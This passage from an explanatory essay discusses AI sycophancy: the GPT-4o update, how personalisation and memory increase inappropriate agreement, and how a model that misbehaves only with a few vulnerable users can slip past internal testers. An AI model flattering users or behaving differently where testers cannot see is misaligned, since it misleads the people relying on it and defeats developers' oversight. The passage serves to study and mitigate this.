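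Personalisation may also work against the other remedies. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. It also acknowledged that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The description had this effect without further training, so it may be necessary to tell an assistant that a user prefers short emails while withholding her opinions on the subject she is asking about.

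OpenAI now says that it will hold back a launch because of testers' doubts, even when live trials look good. That policy might have stopped the April update, which some internal testers found odd. Testers would be less likely to notice a model that misbehaves only with a few vulnerable people, because they would have to resemble those people to see it. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from training, which contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Only the developer can do this, since outsiders don't have the conversations.
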